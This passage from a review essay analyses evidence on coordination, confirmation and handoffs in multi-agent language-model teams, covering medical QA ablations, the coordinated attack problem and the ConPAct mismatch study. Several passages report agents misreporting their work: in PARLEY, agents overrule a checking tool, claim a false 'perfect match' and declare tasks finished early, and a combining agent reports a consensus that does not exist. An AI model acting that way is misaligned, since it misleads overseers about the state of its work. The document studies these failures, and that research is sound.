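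The breakdown by team size undermines both comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, the scores of 84.0 and 80.0 come from teams of four, but the single-agent score of 75.3 comes from the series with teams of three. In the four-agent series, one agent scored 84.0, so the shared model brought no improvement and the closed loop scored 4 points lower. On MedQA, the two components tie at 89.0 when both teams have three agents.

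These are the matched results for four of the benchmarks. PubMedQA has yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, PathVQA has questions about pathology images, and PMC-VQA has questions about figures from medical papers.

| Benchmark | Team size | One agent | Shared model | Closed loop | All components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2 | 73.3 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| | 3 | 75.3 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
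| | 4 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| PubMedQA | 2 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| | 3 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 63.3 |
| | 4 | 56.7 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| PathVQA | 2 | 57.9 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 74.7 |
| | 3 | 57.9 | 76.0 | 73.3 | 72.0 |
| | 4 | 57.9 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| PMC-VQA | 2 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| | 3 | 49.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 43.3 |
| | 4 | 49.0 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 42.0 |

In five of the twelve rows, the team with every component switched on did worse than a single agent. These include all three PMC-VQA rows, where the team scored 5.7 to 7.0 points lower.

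### How much of this is noise

Three runs of 50 questions give 150 answers. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 150) = 0.033, or 3.3 points.

A comparison involves two such scores, each with its own error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 4.6 points. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a gap must be nearly twice that, about 9 points, before chance is an unlikely explanation. For scores nearer 50 per cent, the threshold is about 11 points.

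This calculation treats the 150 answers as independent. If the three runs repeated the same 50 questions, they provide less information than answers to 150 different questions, and the standard error of a difference could be as high as 8 points. But if both systems answered the same questions, some of the variation due to the choice of questions cancels out. Some scores are also impossible with 150 answers. For example, a score of 89.0 per cent would require 133.5 correct answers. It matches 89 correct out of 100, so that configuration may have had only two complete runs.

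The single-agent scores in the table are evidence of noise. The single agent is the same whatever size of team it is compared with, yet its score ranges from 56.7 to 71.0 on PubMedQA and from 73.3 to 84.0 on MMLU-Pro. These differences come from the choice of questions or from chance in the model's answers, and they are larger than any effect of the shared mental model or closed-loop communication on either benchmark.

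PathVQA is the only benchmark where the gains exceed the threshold. The shared model beat a single agent there by 11.4 to 18.1 points and the closed loop beat it by 12.1 to 15.4, though the smallest of these gaps is barely above the threshold. But the other four components, each switched on alone, scored between 68.0 and 74.0 on the same benchmark, so the gain is not specific to shared models or confirmation.

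The pattern is even clearer in the averages over all twelve rows, where five of the six teamwork components score within a point of each other despite being quite different. The shared model averages 67.5, the closed loop 67.7, mutual monitoring 67.9, team orientation 67.3 and mutual trust 67.2. Leadership averages 64.5, and a single agent averages 61.8. MDAgents, a medical agent system by another group that Mishra and colleagues ran for comparison, averages 66.6 on the same rows.

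The obvious explanation is that the teams benefit from something they all have, such as several attempts at the question and a vote. Testing this would require a team with all six components switched off, which the comparison lacks. The comparison switches on each component separately but always measures it against a single agent, so it can't separate the component's effect from the effect of having a team. Another useful control would be a single agent that answers the question several times and takes a majority vote, which would require much less compute.

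One other difference looks too large to be chance. Averaged over team sizes on PMC-VQA, the closed loop alone scored 52.7 and all components together scored 42.9. The closed loop probably doesn't explain the gap, since the full system includes leadership, which averaged only 41.8 on its own. If the effect is real, my best guess is that a leader that misreads an image misleads the other agents.

### The 2026 revision

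The revised paper has five components instead of six because it omits closed-loop communication. It still lists closed-loop communication among the mechanisms in the Salas model, and the method section does not explain the change. There are therefore no later results for closed-loop communication in this system.

The revision also changes the argument. It focuses mostly on small models that a clinic could run on its own hardware, chiefly Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has about four billion parameters. Mishra and colleagues argue that such models need the support of teamwork, while a large model already does well alone. They also stress efficiency. With Gemma, their full system used an average of 2,748 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question, while four rival agent systems used between 5,698 and 20,788. On text questions, however, the team used about four times as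 many tokens as a single agent and made 14 model calls instead of one.

What the extra computation bought is less clear. In the tests of separate components with Gemma, again on 50 questions and three runs, the full system averaged 52.1 per cent over the eight benchmarks. The best single-agent settings also averaged 52.1. This is a slightly unfair comparison, because the single-agent figure takes whichever of three ways of prompting did best on each benchmark, and nobody would know that in advance. With one method fixed throughout, the averages are:

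| Configuration (Gemma-3-4B) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, question only | 46.3 |
| One agent, asked to reason step by step | 49.3 |
| One agent, shown three worked examples | 50.6 |
| Team with all components | 52.1 |
| Team with the shared model only | 53.7 |

The shared model has the highest average of any configuration in the revision, which is the best evidence for it here. Each average covers 1,200 answers across eight benchmarks, so the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 2 points. The shared model's lead of 7.4 points over an agent given only the question is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its leads of 3.1 points over an agent with three worked examples and 1.6 points over the full system could be.

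The averages were equal at 52.1, but scores on individual benchmarks differed widely. The full system beat the best single-agent setting on MedBullets, a set of board-exam questions, by 46.7 to 34.6, but lost on PathVQA by 56.7 to 74.4. PathVQA is the benchmark on which every GPT-4o team had gained in 2025.

Even that earlier gain now looks doubtful. In the revision, a single GPT-4o agent scores between 72.0 and 74.7 on PathVQA, depending on the prompt, compared with 57.9 in the 2025 version. The 2025 teams with the shared model or the closed loop scored between 69.3 and 76.0. The two versions may have used different questions or prompts, so the comparison is rough. But if the newer baseline is more accurate, the one gain larger than the noise was due to the single agent's low score in the 2025 version.

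Several numbers in the revised text also disagree with the paper's tables and charts. The text reports that the shared model scored 64.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro with Gemma, 30.7 points above one agent, but the chart caption for the same experiment gives 41.7. A score of 41.7 would be 9.4 points above the best single-agent score in the tables, 32.3, which is within the noise. An appendix gives the full system's average as 58.0, not 52.1. I would rely on the tables, because their averages can be recomputed from their entries. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation lacks thorough statistical testing.

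### Whether exam questions can test coordination

The case for this design is reasonable but limited. Diagnosis often requires several specialties, and earlier medical agent systems, as Mishra and colleagues point out, fixed a pattern of interaction without testing which parts of it helped. Switching each component on or off separately makes that test possible. Mishra and colleagues found that the best component varied by benchmark, and took this as a reason to run all of them together, so that one can make up for another's weakness and nobody has to tune the system for each task. Benchmarks with answer keys also let researchers score thousands of answers without relying on a judge's opinion of the teamwork.

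Medical question answering leaves little room for either component to help, because each agent sees the full case and all the answer options and could answer alone. A shared model is meant to help members fit their parts of the work together, but here the work is not divided. Every agent also has the same text in its context before the shared-model component is switched on, which already meets the first condition for sharing. Confirmation adds little because the receiver can check any statement about the patient by rereading the question. Both components have more chance to help in tasks where the agents hold different facts.

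The agents also rarely disagree. In the revision, their separate answers produced no consensus on 1.7 per cent of text questions and 10.1 per cent of image questions. For text, that is less than one question in a sample of 50. If discussion changes the outcome only when agents disagree, better discussion can add at most 1.7 points on text. Detecting an effect of that size at 80 per cent accuracy would take more than 4,000 answers from each configuration, and these experiments had 150.

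However, the 1.7 per cent comes from the full system, in which the agents read the shared block before answering separately, so the block may have produced some of the agreement. Discussion could also, in principle, overturn a unanimous mistake.

The revision's worked example shows that agents may have little left to coordinate. The question asks for the best initial combination of drugs for a 58-year-old man with heart failure. A cardiologist, a pharmacologist and an internist all choose the right option in their separate answers. The leader then challenges the internist for having called another option reasonable, the internist explains why it is inferior, and all three rank the options identically. The discussion did not change the decision, although Mishra and colleagues credit all five components with a measurable contribution to it. The shared block may have helped earlier, by pointing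 out that "initial" rules out drugs that doctors add later. But a single agent could be given the same hint, and if it did equally well, the benefit would come from analysing the question, not from sharing the analysis.

### What medical teams do on the way to consensus

Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentAudit*, ran a much larger comparison and also examined the discussions. In the current 2026 version, they tested six medical agent systems on six benchmarks, with four models for text and four for images. Each system answered 100 questions for every pairing of benchmark and model, for a total of 14,400 cases. A single model also answered the same questions alone.

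In the pooled published scores, the single models got 73.7 per cent and the teams 73.3. Five of the six systems are within a point of the single models. The sixth, HealthcareAgent, in which one agent makes a preliminary analysis and others review its safety, is 3.5 points below them. Some pairings of system and model showed larger differences. ColaCare raised the small Qwen model's score from 77 to 87 on a set of radiology images but lowered GPT-5.2's from 77 to 69 on PubMedQA. Each of these scores comes from 100 questions, so many of the differences will be due to chance. *MedAgentBoard* (2025), a benchmark that shares an author with the audit, likewise found that agent teams did not consistently beat the best single model on medical questions.

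Gu and colleagues had another model, Gemini-3-Flash, read each discussion at set points and look for ten kinds of failure. Repetition, in which an agent restated earlier conclusions without adding evidence or correcting anything, was by far the most common. It occurred at least once in 98.4 per cent of the audited cases and at 86.9 per cent of the points where the auditor looked for it. Repetition is harmless when the first answer is right, and the first version of the audit noted that in many successful cases every agent had the correct answer from the start. But it does mean that discussion rarely corrected a unanimous mistake, which was the main way it could still have helped agents that agreed.

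In 28.8 per cent of cases, the agent that combined the opinions relied on a speaker's title or style instead of checking the claim against the case. In one case, specialist agents looked at the same pelvic scan in two rounds. Two of them still answered A in the second round, but the combining agent chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" had chosen it. Knowing who has which expertise can help a human team, but these specialists were all instances of one model, and the label in the prompt gave the radiology agent no training the others lacked.

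Outright suppression of a correct minority was rarer, at 5.1 per cent of cases, partly because there has to be a correct minority first. It became more common in later rounds, as did other failures:

| Failure when opinions are combined | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on a speaker's title or style | 35.3% | 63.2% | 68.8% |
| Ignoring contradictions between the agents' reasons | 3.4% | 53.2% | 69.8% |

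Several of the systems stop as soon as the agents agree, so the second and third rounds contain mainly cases hard enough to make the agents disagree. The rates therefore don't establish that longer discussion causes the failures, but they do show that extra rounds worked poorly for those cases.

The reliability of the percentages depends on the automated auditor. Six clinicians re-judged 400 of its decisions without seeing its answers, with three clinicians on each, and Gu and colleagues take the result as support for automated auditing. They add that some categories, such as whether an agent really reasoned like a specialist, still involve clinical judgement. I would put more weight on the sharp contrast between common and rare failures than on any single figure.

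The contradictions bear most directly on whether the agents share a model. In one case, three specialists all chose option E but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The combining agent described this as a variation in terminology and reported a consensus. A program that compared the three answers would also have found agreement, and the disagreement would have shown up only if someone had asked the agents how to stage the next patient.

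## What a confirmation can and cannot establish

A confirmation can hide a misunderstanding, as the specialists' matching answers did. The sender learns something from a reply only if a receiver that had misunderstood would probably have replied differently. We can therefore rank confirmations by the mistakes they would reveal.

### Five kinds of confirmation

Take the online shop again. The mover writes to the tester, "Stop the tests before the database moves on Friday at 6." It means 6 a.m., but the tester reads 6 p.m. These are five ways to confirm the order, from weakest to strongest:

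| Confirmation | In this case | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | "Message received." | The message reached the tester. |
| Verbatim repetition | "Stop the tests before the database moves on Friday at 6." | The words arrived intact. |
| Paraphrase | "The tests have to end before Friday's move at 6." | The tester can put the order in other words, though the ambiguity may survive. |
| Consequences for the next action | "I will stop the tests at 5:55 p.m. on Friday." | What the tester says it will do, which exposes the mistake. |
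| Independent check | Just before the move, a program looks for running tests. | Whether the tests have stopped. |

Software already handles receipt well. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (2026) measures handshakes, the exchanges that open a connection between an agent and a tool or another agent. The older handshake of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, opens the session, signals readiness and lists the available tools in separate exchanges. The agent then knows that the other side is ready and has the right tool. But it can't tell how the other side will interpret a task message, because none has been sent yet.

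Verbatim repetition adds little evidence that the tester understood, because it can copy "6" from its context without working out which 6 is meant. If the tester would return the exact words 99 per cent of the time whether or not it had misread them, the repetition gives the mover no reason to change its estimate of the risk of a misreading. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) similarly warn in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* that a model working with people can produce the outward signs of grounding by repeating words, without any shared plan. Exact repetition is still useful when an order passes through several agents, because a program can compare the last copy with the original and detect any change.

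A paraphrase is better evidence because the receiver has to choose its own words, but it can still repeat an ambiguous phrase. Stating the consequences works better than paraphrasing, provided the statement includes the detail that separates the two readings. "I will stop the tests in good time" describes the tester's next action but fits either reading.

All four replies are still text from the receiver, and they concern only what the sender meant, which may be wrong. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), a model reviewed its answers to 400 questions with either a message from another agent or a neutral placeholder in view. With the message in view, the model changed 34 correct answers to wrong ones, significantly more than the number of wrong answers it corrected. A read-back does not protect against this because it can only establish that the receiver understood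 what the sender wrote.

Of the five, only an independent check can catch a false message. *PCM* (2026) describes a way to build such checks into messages. When an agent reports that something happened, it attaches the log records that support each claim, and the receiver's software marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A secure channel cannot replace this check, because it proves only who sent the message, not whether the claims are true. The difficult part is matching a record to a claim. For example, a record that a person approved a step named "refund-81-approved" does not establish that anyone approved a refund, because the step may only have read a file.

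### What confirmation costs

The rates and message lengths in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent misreads 10 per cent of its orders. If verbatim repetition catches none of these misreadings, 10 per cent of orders are still wrong afterwards. If a statement of consequences lets the sender catch and correct 70 per cent of them, the share still wrong is

10% × (1 − 0.7) = 3%.

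Suppose an order takes 60 tokens, repeating it takes 60, stating its consequences takes 40, and replying "Correct" takes 5. When the sender catches a mistake, it sends a 60-token correction, the receiver states the consequences again, and the sender confirms them.

| Method (invented figures) | Messages per order | Tokens written per order | Orders still misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 1 | 60 | 10% |
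| Verbatim repetition | 3 | 125 | 10% |
| Consequences | 3.14 | 112 | 3% |

Stating the consequences adds 52 tokens per order and prevents seven misreadings per hundred orders, or about 740 tokens per misreading prevented. The extra tokens are well worth using if a misreading would lead a coding agent to build the wrong feature.

But the text that agents read usually costs more than the text they write, because each extra message requires another model run, which processes the whole context again. If each context holds 20,000 tokens, the 2.14 extra messages add about 43,000 tokens of reading per order, or roughly 610,000 for each misreading prevented. Providers often charge less for text a model has recently processed, but the cost is still a good reason not to confirm everything. The example also favors confirmation by assuming that every correction works and that the sender never rejects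 a correct statement.

A sensible rule is to confirm orders whose failure would be expensive or hard to undo, and to confirm several at once where possible.

### The coordinated attack problem

Confirmation would have another limit even if receivers understood every message perfectly. Computer scientists know this limit from the coordinated attack problem, a puzzle that Jim Gray introduced in 1978.

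Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. Neither will attack unless he is certain the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

General A sends the message "Attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A will not attack. B therefore sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now A knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement got through. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but would then be waiting for a reply to that. Even if every message arrives, the sender of the latest one is always uncertain whether it did.

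Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no cleverer exchange will help. Suppose a procedure sometimes leads the generals to attack but never lets one attack alone, and take the case in which they attack after the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would have attacked even if it had been lost. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must also attack without receiving that message. One fewer message would then have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. That number cannot be zero either, because the generals have no plan to attack without communicating. So under any procedure that prevents a lone attack, the generals never attack at all.

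The generals lack common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge. Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed joint attack requires every level, so no finite number of confirmations is enough. They also proved that when messages may fail to arrive, a group can't gain common knowledge of anything that would not have been common knowledge without any messages.

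Reliable delivery is not enough for common knowledge if the timing is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and both sides know this. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has the message, and another second for each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows". Common knowledge requires every level, so the two sides never reach it. If every message takes exactly one second, though, they have common knowledge one second after the message is sent. A shared clock has the same effect if the message includes the time it was sent.

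### Working with less than common knowledge

Computers and people coordinate all the time, and Halpern and Moses explain why this doesn't contradict the proof. Common knowledge is necessary for actions that must be simultaneous and certain, but most tasks don't require simultaneity or certainty. In the shop, the mover must not start until the tests have stopped, but the tester can safely stop without knowing whether the mover is ready. A single message, "The tests have stopped", is enough. If it gets lost, the mover waits and asks again, and the database moves a little late. The generals can't act one after the other like this, because whoever attacks first may be attacking alone.

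The generals could also settle for a high probability that the order arrives. If the enemy catches one messenger in ten, independently of the others, three messengers carrying the same order will all fail about once in a thousand attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If General A accepts that risk, he doesn't need a reply.

Distributed computing relies on compromises like these. A computer that sends a packet keeps a copy until the acknowledgement arrives, and sends the packet again if none comes. The receiver may then get the same packet twice, so each packet carries a number and the receiver discards duplicates. Agents need the same precaution, because a receiver should not pay twice when the acknowledgement of a payment order gets lost and the sender repeats the order. Databases kept at several sites involve a different compromise. The sites record a transaction at slightly different moments, so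 their histories briefly disagree, and designers have to make sure that nothing important depends on the histories matching during that time.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, argue that much of this engineering applies to agent teams. Agents, like networked computers, see only their own part of the task, exchange messages, work at the same time and make errors. But computers exchange messages in fixed formats, and theories of distributed computing often assume well-defined failures, such as a crash. Agents write in ambiguous language and can misunderstand it. An agent can also acknowledge an order and then carry out a different one, whereas a computer's software determines what it does after acknowledging a packet.

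A reliable shared record can replace a long chain of confirmations. Halpern and Moses consider processors whose knowledge comes from one common memory. In that case, whatever one processor knows is common knowledge. Agents that share a file do not quite meet this condition, because they read it at different times and then work from the copies in their contexts, which may be out of date. It is safer for the program that runs the mover to read the entry for the tests immediately before the move and start the move only if the entry is "stopped". The mover then doesn't need to know what the tester believes.

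Halpern and Moses treat a processor as knowing everything that follows from its information, whether or not it works this out. Their impossibility result holds even for such perfect reasoners, so it also applies to language models. The favourable result about common memory transfers less well, because agents can read the same sentence differently, as the mover and the tester did. Finding such differences requires comparing the agents' own reports of the state.

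### How agents check their work together

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) tested pairs of GPT-4o agents on four puzzles that divide information or abilities between the partners. The agents saw the puzzles as screenshots, talked by text and had up to 30 turns. For each puzzle, they held 100 ordinary conversations and 50 in which both agents received extra instructions about collaboration.

| Puzzle | What each agent can see or do | Solved | Solved with extra instructions |
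|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | One sees the target sequence of four symbols, the other places them | 34% | 46% |
| Map | One sees the map, the other moves without seeing it | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | Both see the grid, but one places only X and the other only O | 73% | 80% |
| Scenes | Each sees a version of a picture with different objects missing | 80% | 88% |
| All four | | 60.5% | 70.5% |

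GPT-4o also acted as judge and identified 1,621 mistakes, which a program then grouped by similarity. The largest group, at 34.7 per cent, was failed verification, in which agents did not check their progress, declared the task finished too early or lost track of its current state. The next largest groups were ignoring feedback (21.2 per cent), unclear or redundant communication (17.4 per cent) and losing track of earlier attempts (15.1 per cent). Spatial reasoning errors and misread images made up the remaining 11.6 per cent.

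In one grid puzzle, a checking tool reported one remaining difference between the grid and its target. The agents declared that the two "perfectly match" and attributed the reported difference to an error in the tool. They overruled the strongest kind of confirmation available, each relying on agreement from a partner that was a copy of the same model looking at the same image. A builder can prevent this by using the tool's result, rather than the agents' judgment, to determine when the task is finished.

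That is a single case, and the 34.7 per cent figure covers many other kinds of failed verification. Failed verification was also more common in successful conversations (89.3 per cent had at least one instance) than in unsuccessful ones (70.3 per cent). Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs may check more often and so have more chances to make this kind of mistake. After they controlled for the puzzle and the other kinds of mistake, failed verification was associated with failure. Ignoring feedback was a much clearer sign of failure, appearing in 78.5 per cent of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5 per cent of successful ones.

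The extra instructions told agents to confirm their shared understanding before proceeding, but also gave other advice, such as to use feedback, test one change at a time and never resubmit a rejected answer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of confirming from that of the other advice. The overall improvement of 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), although no single puzzle shows a clear effect. GPT-4o is an old model, so the success rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

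### Whether extra turns help

Confirmation takes extra turns, so agents that use turns well should do better when they have more of them. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested this by limiting each player to 128 tokens in total, split evenly over a conversation of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. In principle, more turns should never hurt, because players can spread what they would have said in two turns over the longer conversation and ignore each other's messages in between.

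The models played five games, with 1,000 examples of each. Depending on the game, they had to decide which of two chess positions came earlier, answer a question about two pictures, identify a photograph or an abstract shape from a partner's description, or find the one person who appeared in both players' lists. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4o, and small versions of Qwen-VL and Gemma. Their results mostly stayed flat or got worse with more turns, and newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends.

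The decline was clearest when players had to identify a photograph or shape, mainly because they stopped too soon. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of the 16 available turns on average for photographs, although players were urged to continue until they were sure. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason before replying, its score on questions about two pictures fell from 61.5 per cent with 2 turns to 58.8 per cent with 16. Without that reasoning, its score rose from 53.2 to 59.3 per cent, so conversation may partly make up for the lack of private reasoning.

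Results improved substantially only in the game with lists of people, but apparently for the wrong reason, since players often guessed one person after another until they found a match. A simple program that proposed random people did better at 16 turns than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. In one winning game, a player accepted a match without confirming all the person's details.

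In the chess game, the Gemini models with reasoning accepted correct proposals far more often than wrong ones, so excessive agreeableness does not seem to explain the results. Hernandez and Wilson do describe agents that gave up correct positions when their partners disagreed, but their evidence is a set of excerpts.

In an earlier study, pairs of people identified photographs correctly 86 to 91 per cent of the time, using only about 60 tokens per pair. The comparison is rough because they spoke aloud, had no limit on turns and chose among more photographs. Still, 89 per cent of their conversations contained fillers or short acknowledgements such as "okay", so people did their grounding in very few words.

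### From grounding moves to accepted plans

The study of grounding moves discussed earlier first appeared as a preprint, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). Models were 77.5 per cent less likely than people to make such moves, according to the summary in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025). The researchers also found that training models on people's preferences between responses reduced the number of these moves. This suggests that training partly caused the shortage, which may well differ in later models.

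*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether assistants that work for a person over several months act on what the two have settled. In one scenario, the assistant proposes to decline all future sales pitches. The user agrees in one version of the history and moves on without answering in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

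Across four models and six memory setups, including one with no memory, the assistants got both versions right in at most 23 per cent of pairs. Giving them the full history did not solve the problem, and adding only the text of past proposals often made it worse. With that text added, one system that used a Qwen model carried out 53 per cent of the ignored proposals, up from 26 per cent. When the memory also recorded whether the user had accepted each proposal, Qwen got 34 per cent of pairs right, up from 9 per cent with the proposals alone. DeepSeek rose from 7 to 41 per cent, while Gemini stayed near zero.

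These assistants dealt with people, not other agents, but the result matters for any agent that relies on written memory. For a confirmation to affect later work, the memory has to record who accepted what, and the agent has to use that record.

### Tests of read-backs and handoffs

A search found no controlled trial in which the only change was adding a read-back between agents. The medical study's closed-loop arm comes closest in name, but its agents could all see the full question. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how often models misread each other's messages.

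Five models were given 6,629 factual questions and asked to identify the task each one set. For "Who designed this building?", the options might be to name the person or to give a profession, and the model could also answer that neither fitted or that the request was unclear. Error rates ranged from 1.7 per cent (Qwen3.6) to 10.7 per cent (Nemotron). Much of Nemotron's higher error rate came from the order of the options, so not all of these errors were misreadings.

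The models also answered the questions in separate runs. In 56.4 per cent of all cases, a model identified the task correctly but got the answer wrong, so a correct read-back would not have guaranteed success. When a model misidentified the task, it still answered correctly about a third of the time. A sender that treated the models' task choices as read-backs would therefore have corrected many receivers that were about to get the answer right.

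Clearer messages prevented many of the errors before any confirmation was needed. When another model rewrote the questions using guidance on what tended to cause errors, wrong choices fell from 4.16 to 2.31 per cent. Nearly all the changed messages kept the original question and added a line stating the kind of answer required. The share of wrong final answers fell only slightly, from 59.3 to 58.3 per cent.

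Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose testing words before agents rely on them. If one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases", both might define "high-risk" the same way and still flag different cases, so the test compares their verdicts on the same examples. A word passes only if the upper bound of a confidence interval for their rate of disagreement is within a set threshold. With a threshold of 6 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, a word needs at least 43 examples to pass, even if the agents never disagree.

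They tried this on two versions of a small Qwen model that they had trained to judge online content differently. Only two of the six words, "benign" and "sensitive", passed. Disagreement fell from 5.3 per cent with all six words to 2.6 per cent with those two. The test had 50 new examples, so the second figure can represent only two or three disagreements. The method also leaves the agents without words they may need, including "harmful" and "escalate".

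The evidence for structured handoffs is more direct, though the experiments vary what the first agent leaves behind, not whether the next one confirms it. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents took over interrupted tasks with either the project's files alone or the files and notes from the previous agent. Structured notes raised the share of tasks solved by 1.1 to 10.5 percentage points, depending on the model that took over. With 181 runs per condition, only the largest gain comes close to ruling out chance. The drop in tokens read is more convincing, at 42 to 60 per cent for agents with structured notes. No format was best for every model.

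Fixed fields may matter most for restrictions. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests what happens to an order to stop when it passes between agents. A model acting as auditor found that 28.3 per cent of handoffs lost part of the restriction when they put a deadline before it or summarized it in a way that left the missing approval to a later agent. The auditor found no loss when the restriction was handed over directly as part of the task state.

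A handoff can also fail because the sender has not yet learned what the receiver needs to know. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), one agent played eight lives in an unfamiliar game world and kept its whole history, while eight other agents played one life each and left a 300-character note for the next. The last agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four lives. Between 19 and 48 per cent of what a model gained from a full history was lost in the notes, and neither using a stronger model nor advising the writer removed the loss. Some rules became apparent only after several lives, so no agent in the chain had seen enough to write them down, and the next agent could not have learned them even by reading back every note perfectly.

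## Comparing and reconciling what a planner and an actor believe

When two agents can observe the same situation, a program can compare their state assertions (reports with fixed fields) and point out any conflicts. This is an alternative to notes and read-backs. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system, ConPAct, for teams in which a planner sets short-term goals and an actor carries them out. An earlier experiment, in which agents wrote down their beliefs for their own use, inspired the reports.

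### Written beliefs in a bomb-disposal game

In that experiment, reported in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), three agents searched five connected rooms for five bombs. Defusing a bomb meant cutting up to three coloured wires in the right order, and each agent had cutters for only two of the three colours. Each agent saw the contents of its own room and remembered only the rules and the last two rounds. In one condition, each agent also kept a written list of beliefs, such as each bomb's colours, and updated it every round.

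Teams of GPT-4 agents defused every bomb with or without the lists, but took an average of 12.3 rounds with them and 28.3 without. The lists also raised the share of actions that followed the rules from 71.8 to 86.1 per cent, and the share of correct answers about what a teammate knew from 60.0 to 80.1 per cent. Each condition had only three trials, though the difference in rounds is large compared with the variation between trials.

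The lists were private and nobody compared them, so this is evidence that better memory helps, not that sharing does. An agent that forgets everything after two rounds has a lot to gain from a list, but current models can keep far more in context. Li, Chong and colleagues did suggest comparing what one agent thinks a teammate knows with the teammate's own list. ConPAct makes a simpler comparison, between two agents' reports of the same scene.

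### How ConPAct detects a mismatch

The main tests use Sokoban and MiniGrid. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a box against a wall may be permanently stuck. MiniGrid is a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as fetching a key or opening a door. The planner looks at the board and sets a sub-goal, then the actor looks at the same board and chooses a move. Each also fills in a state assertion without seeing the other's.

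The Sokoban form has four fields: the number of boxes, the number of targets, the number of boxes on targets, and what lies above, right of, below and left of the player. If P[f] and A[f] are the planner's and actor's entries for field f, then

d = 1 if P[f] ≠ A[f] for at least one field f, and d = 0 otherwise.

The mismatch rate is the average of d over all the handoffs at which both reports are complete and valid.

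In one Sokoban run, the sub-goal was to move left and then up so that the player stood immediately left of a box. The planner reported a box directly above the player and open floor to the right, while the actor reported open floor above and a wall to the right. The actor skipped the move left and went up "to get a better view", which would have been harmless if the floor above had been open. Instead, it pushed the box against the upper wall.

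This measure is strict because a single differing entry makes the whole report a mismatch. The Sokoban form contains seven values, three counts and four neighbouring squares. If two agents independently matched on each value 95 per cent of the time, their whole reports would match only about 70 per cent of the time (0.95⁷). A mismatch rate of 30 per cent can therefore occur even when the agents agree on most individual values.

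### How often the two roles disagree

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran 16 pairings of models on 350 levels, eight times each. These are some of the results, with the planner named first:

| Planner → actor | Mismatch, screenshots | Mismatch, text | Success, screenshots | Success, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 → Opus 5 | 26.5% | 9.6% | 86.3% | 95.9% |
| Opus 5 → Sonnet 5 | 64.0% | 11.6% | 33.2% | 72.1% |
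| GPT-5.6-sol → GPT-5.6-sol | 41.6% | 2.5% | 71.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol → GPT-5.6-terra | 61.9% | 9.4% | 47.2% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K3 → Kimi K3 | 44.0% | 41.2% | 23.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B → Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.2% | 89.8% | 8.7% | 20.8% |

For the Claude and GPT models, most of the mismatch disappeared when the agents received the board as text, so the mismatch came largely from misread images. For the other two pairs in the table, text made little difference to the mismatch or slightly increased it, although they still solved more levels with text than with images.

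Agreement did not always mean that the report was correct. With screenshots, two copies of GPT-5.6-sol agreed at 58.4 per cent of handoffs, but the actor's report was fully correct at only 45.4 per cent, so both copies must have given the same wrong report at at least 13 per cent of handoffs.

To measure how much of the disagreement was random, the researchers had each role report eight times on each of 300 fixed observations. With screenshots, two reports by Opus 5 in the same role differed about 27 per cent of the time, and reports from different roles differed 50.3 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were about 38 and 46.4 per cent. The extra disagreement between roles was statistically reliable for all eight models tested, and it must come from the roles' different instructions and histories, because the model and the image were the same. Still, random variation within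 a role could account for most of the disagreement between two copies of GPT-5.6-sol in different roles.

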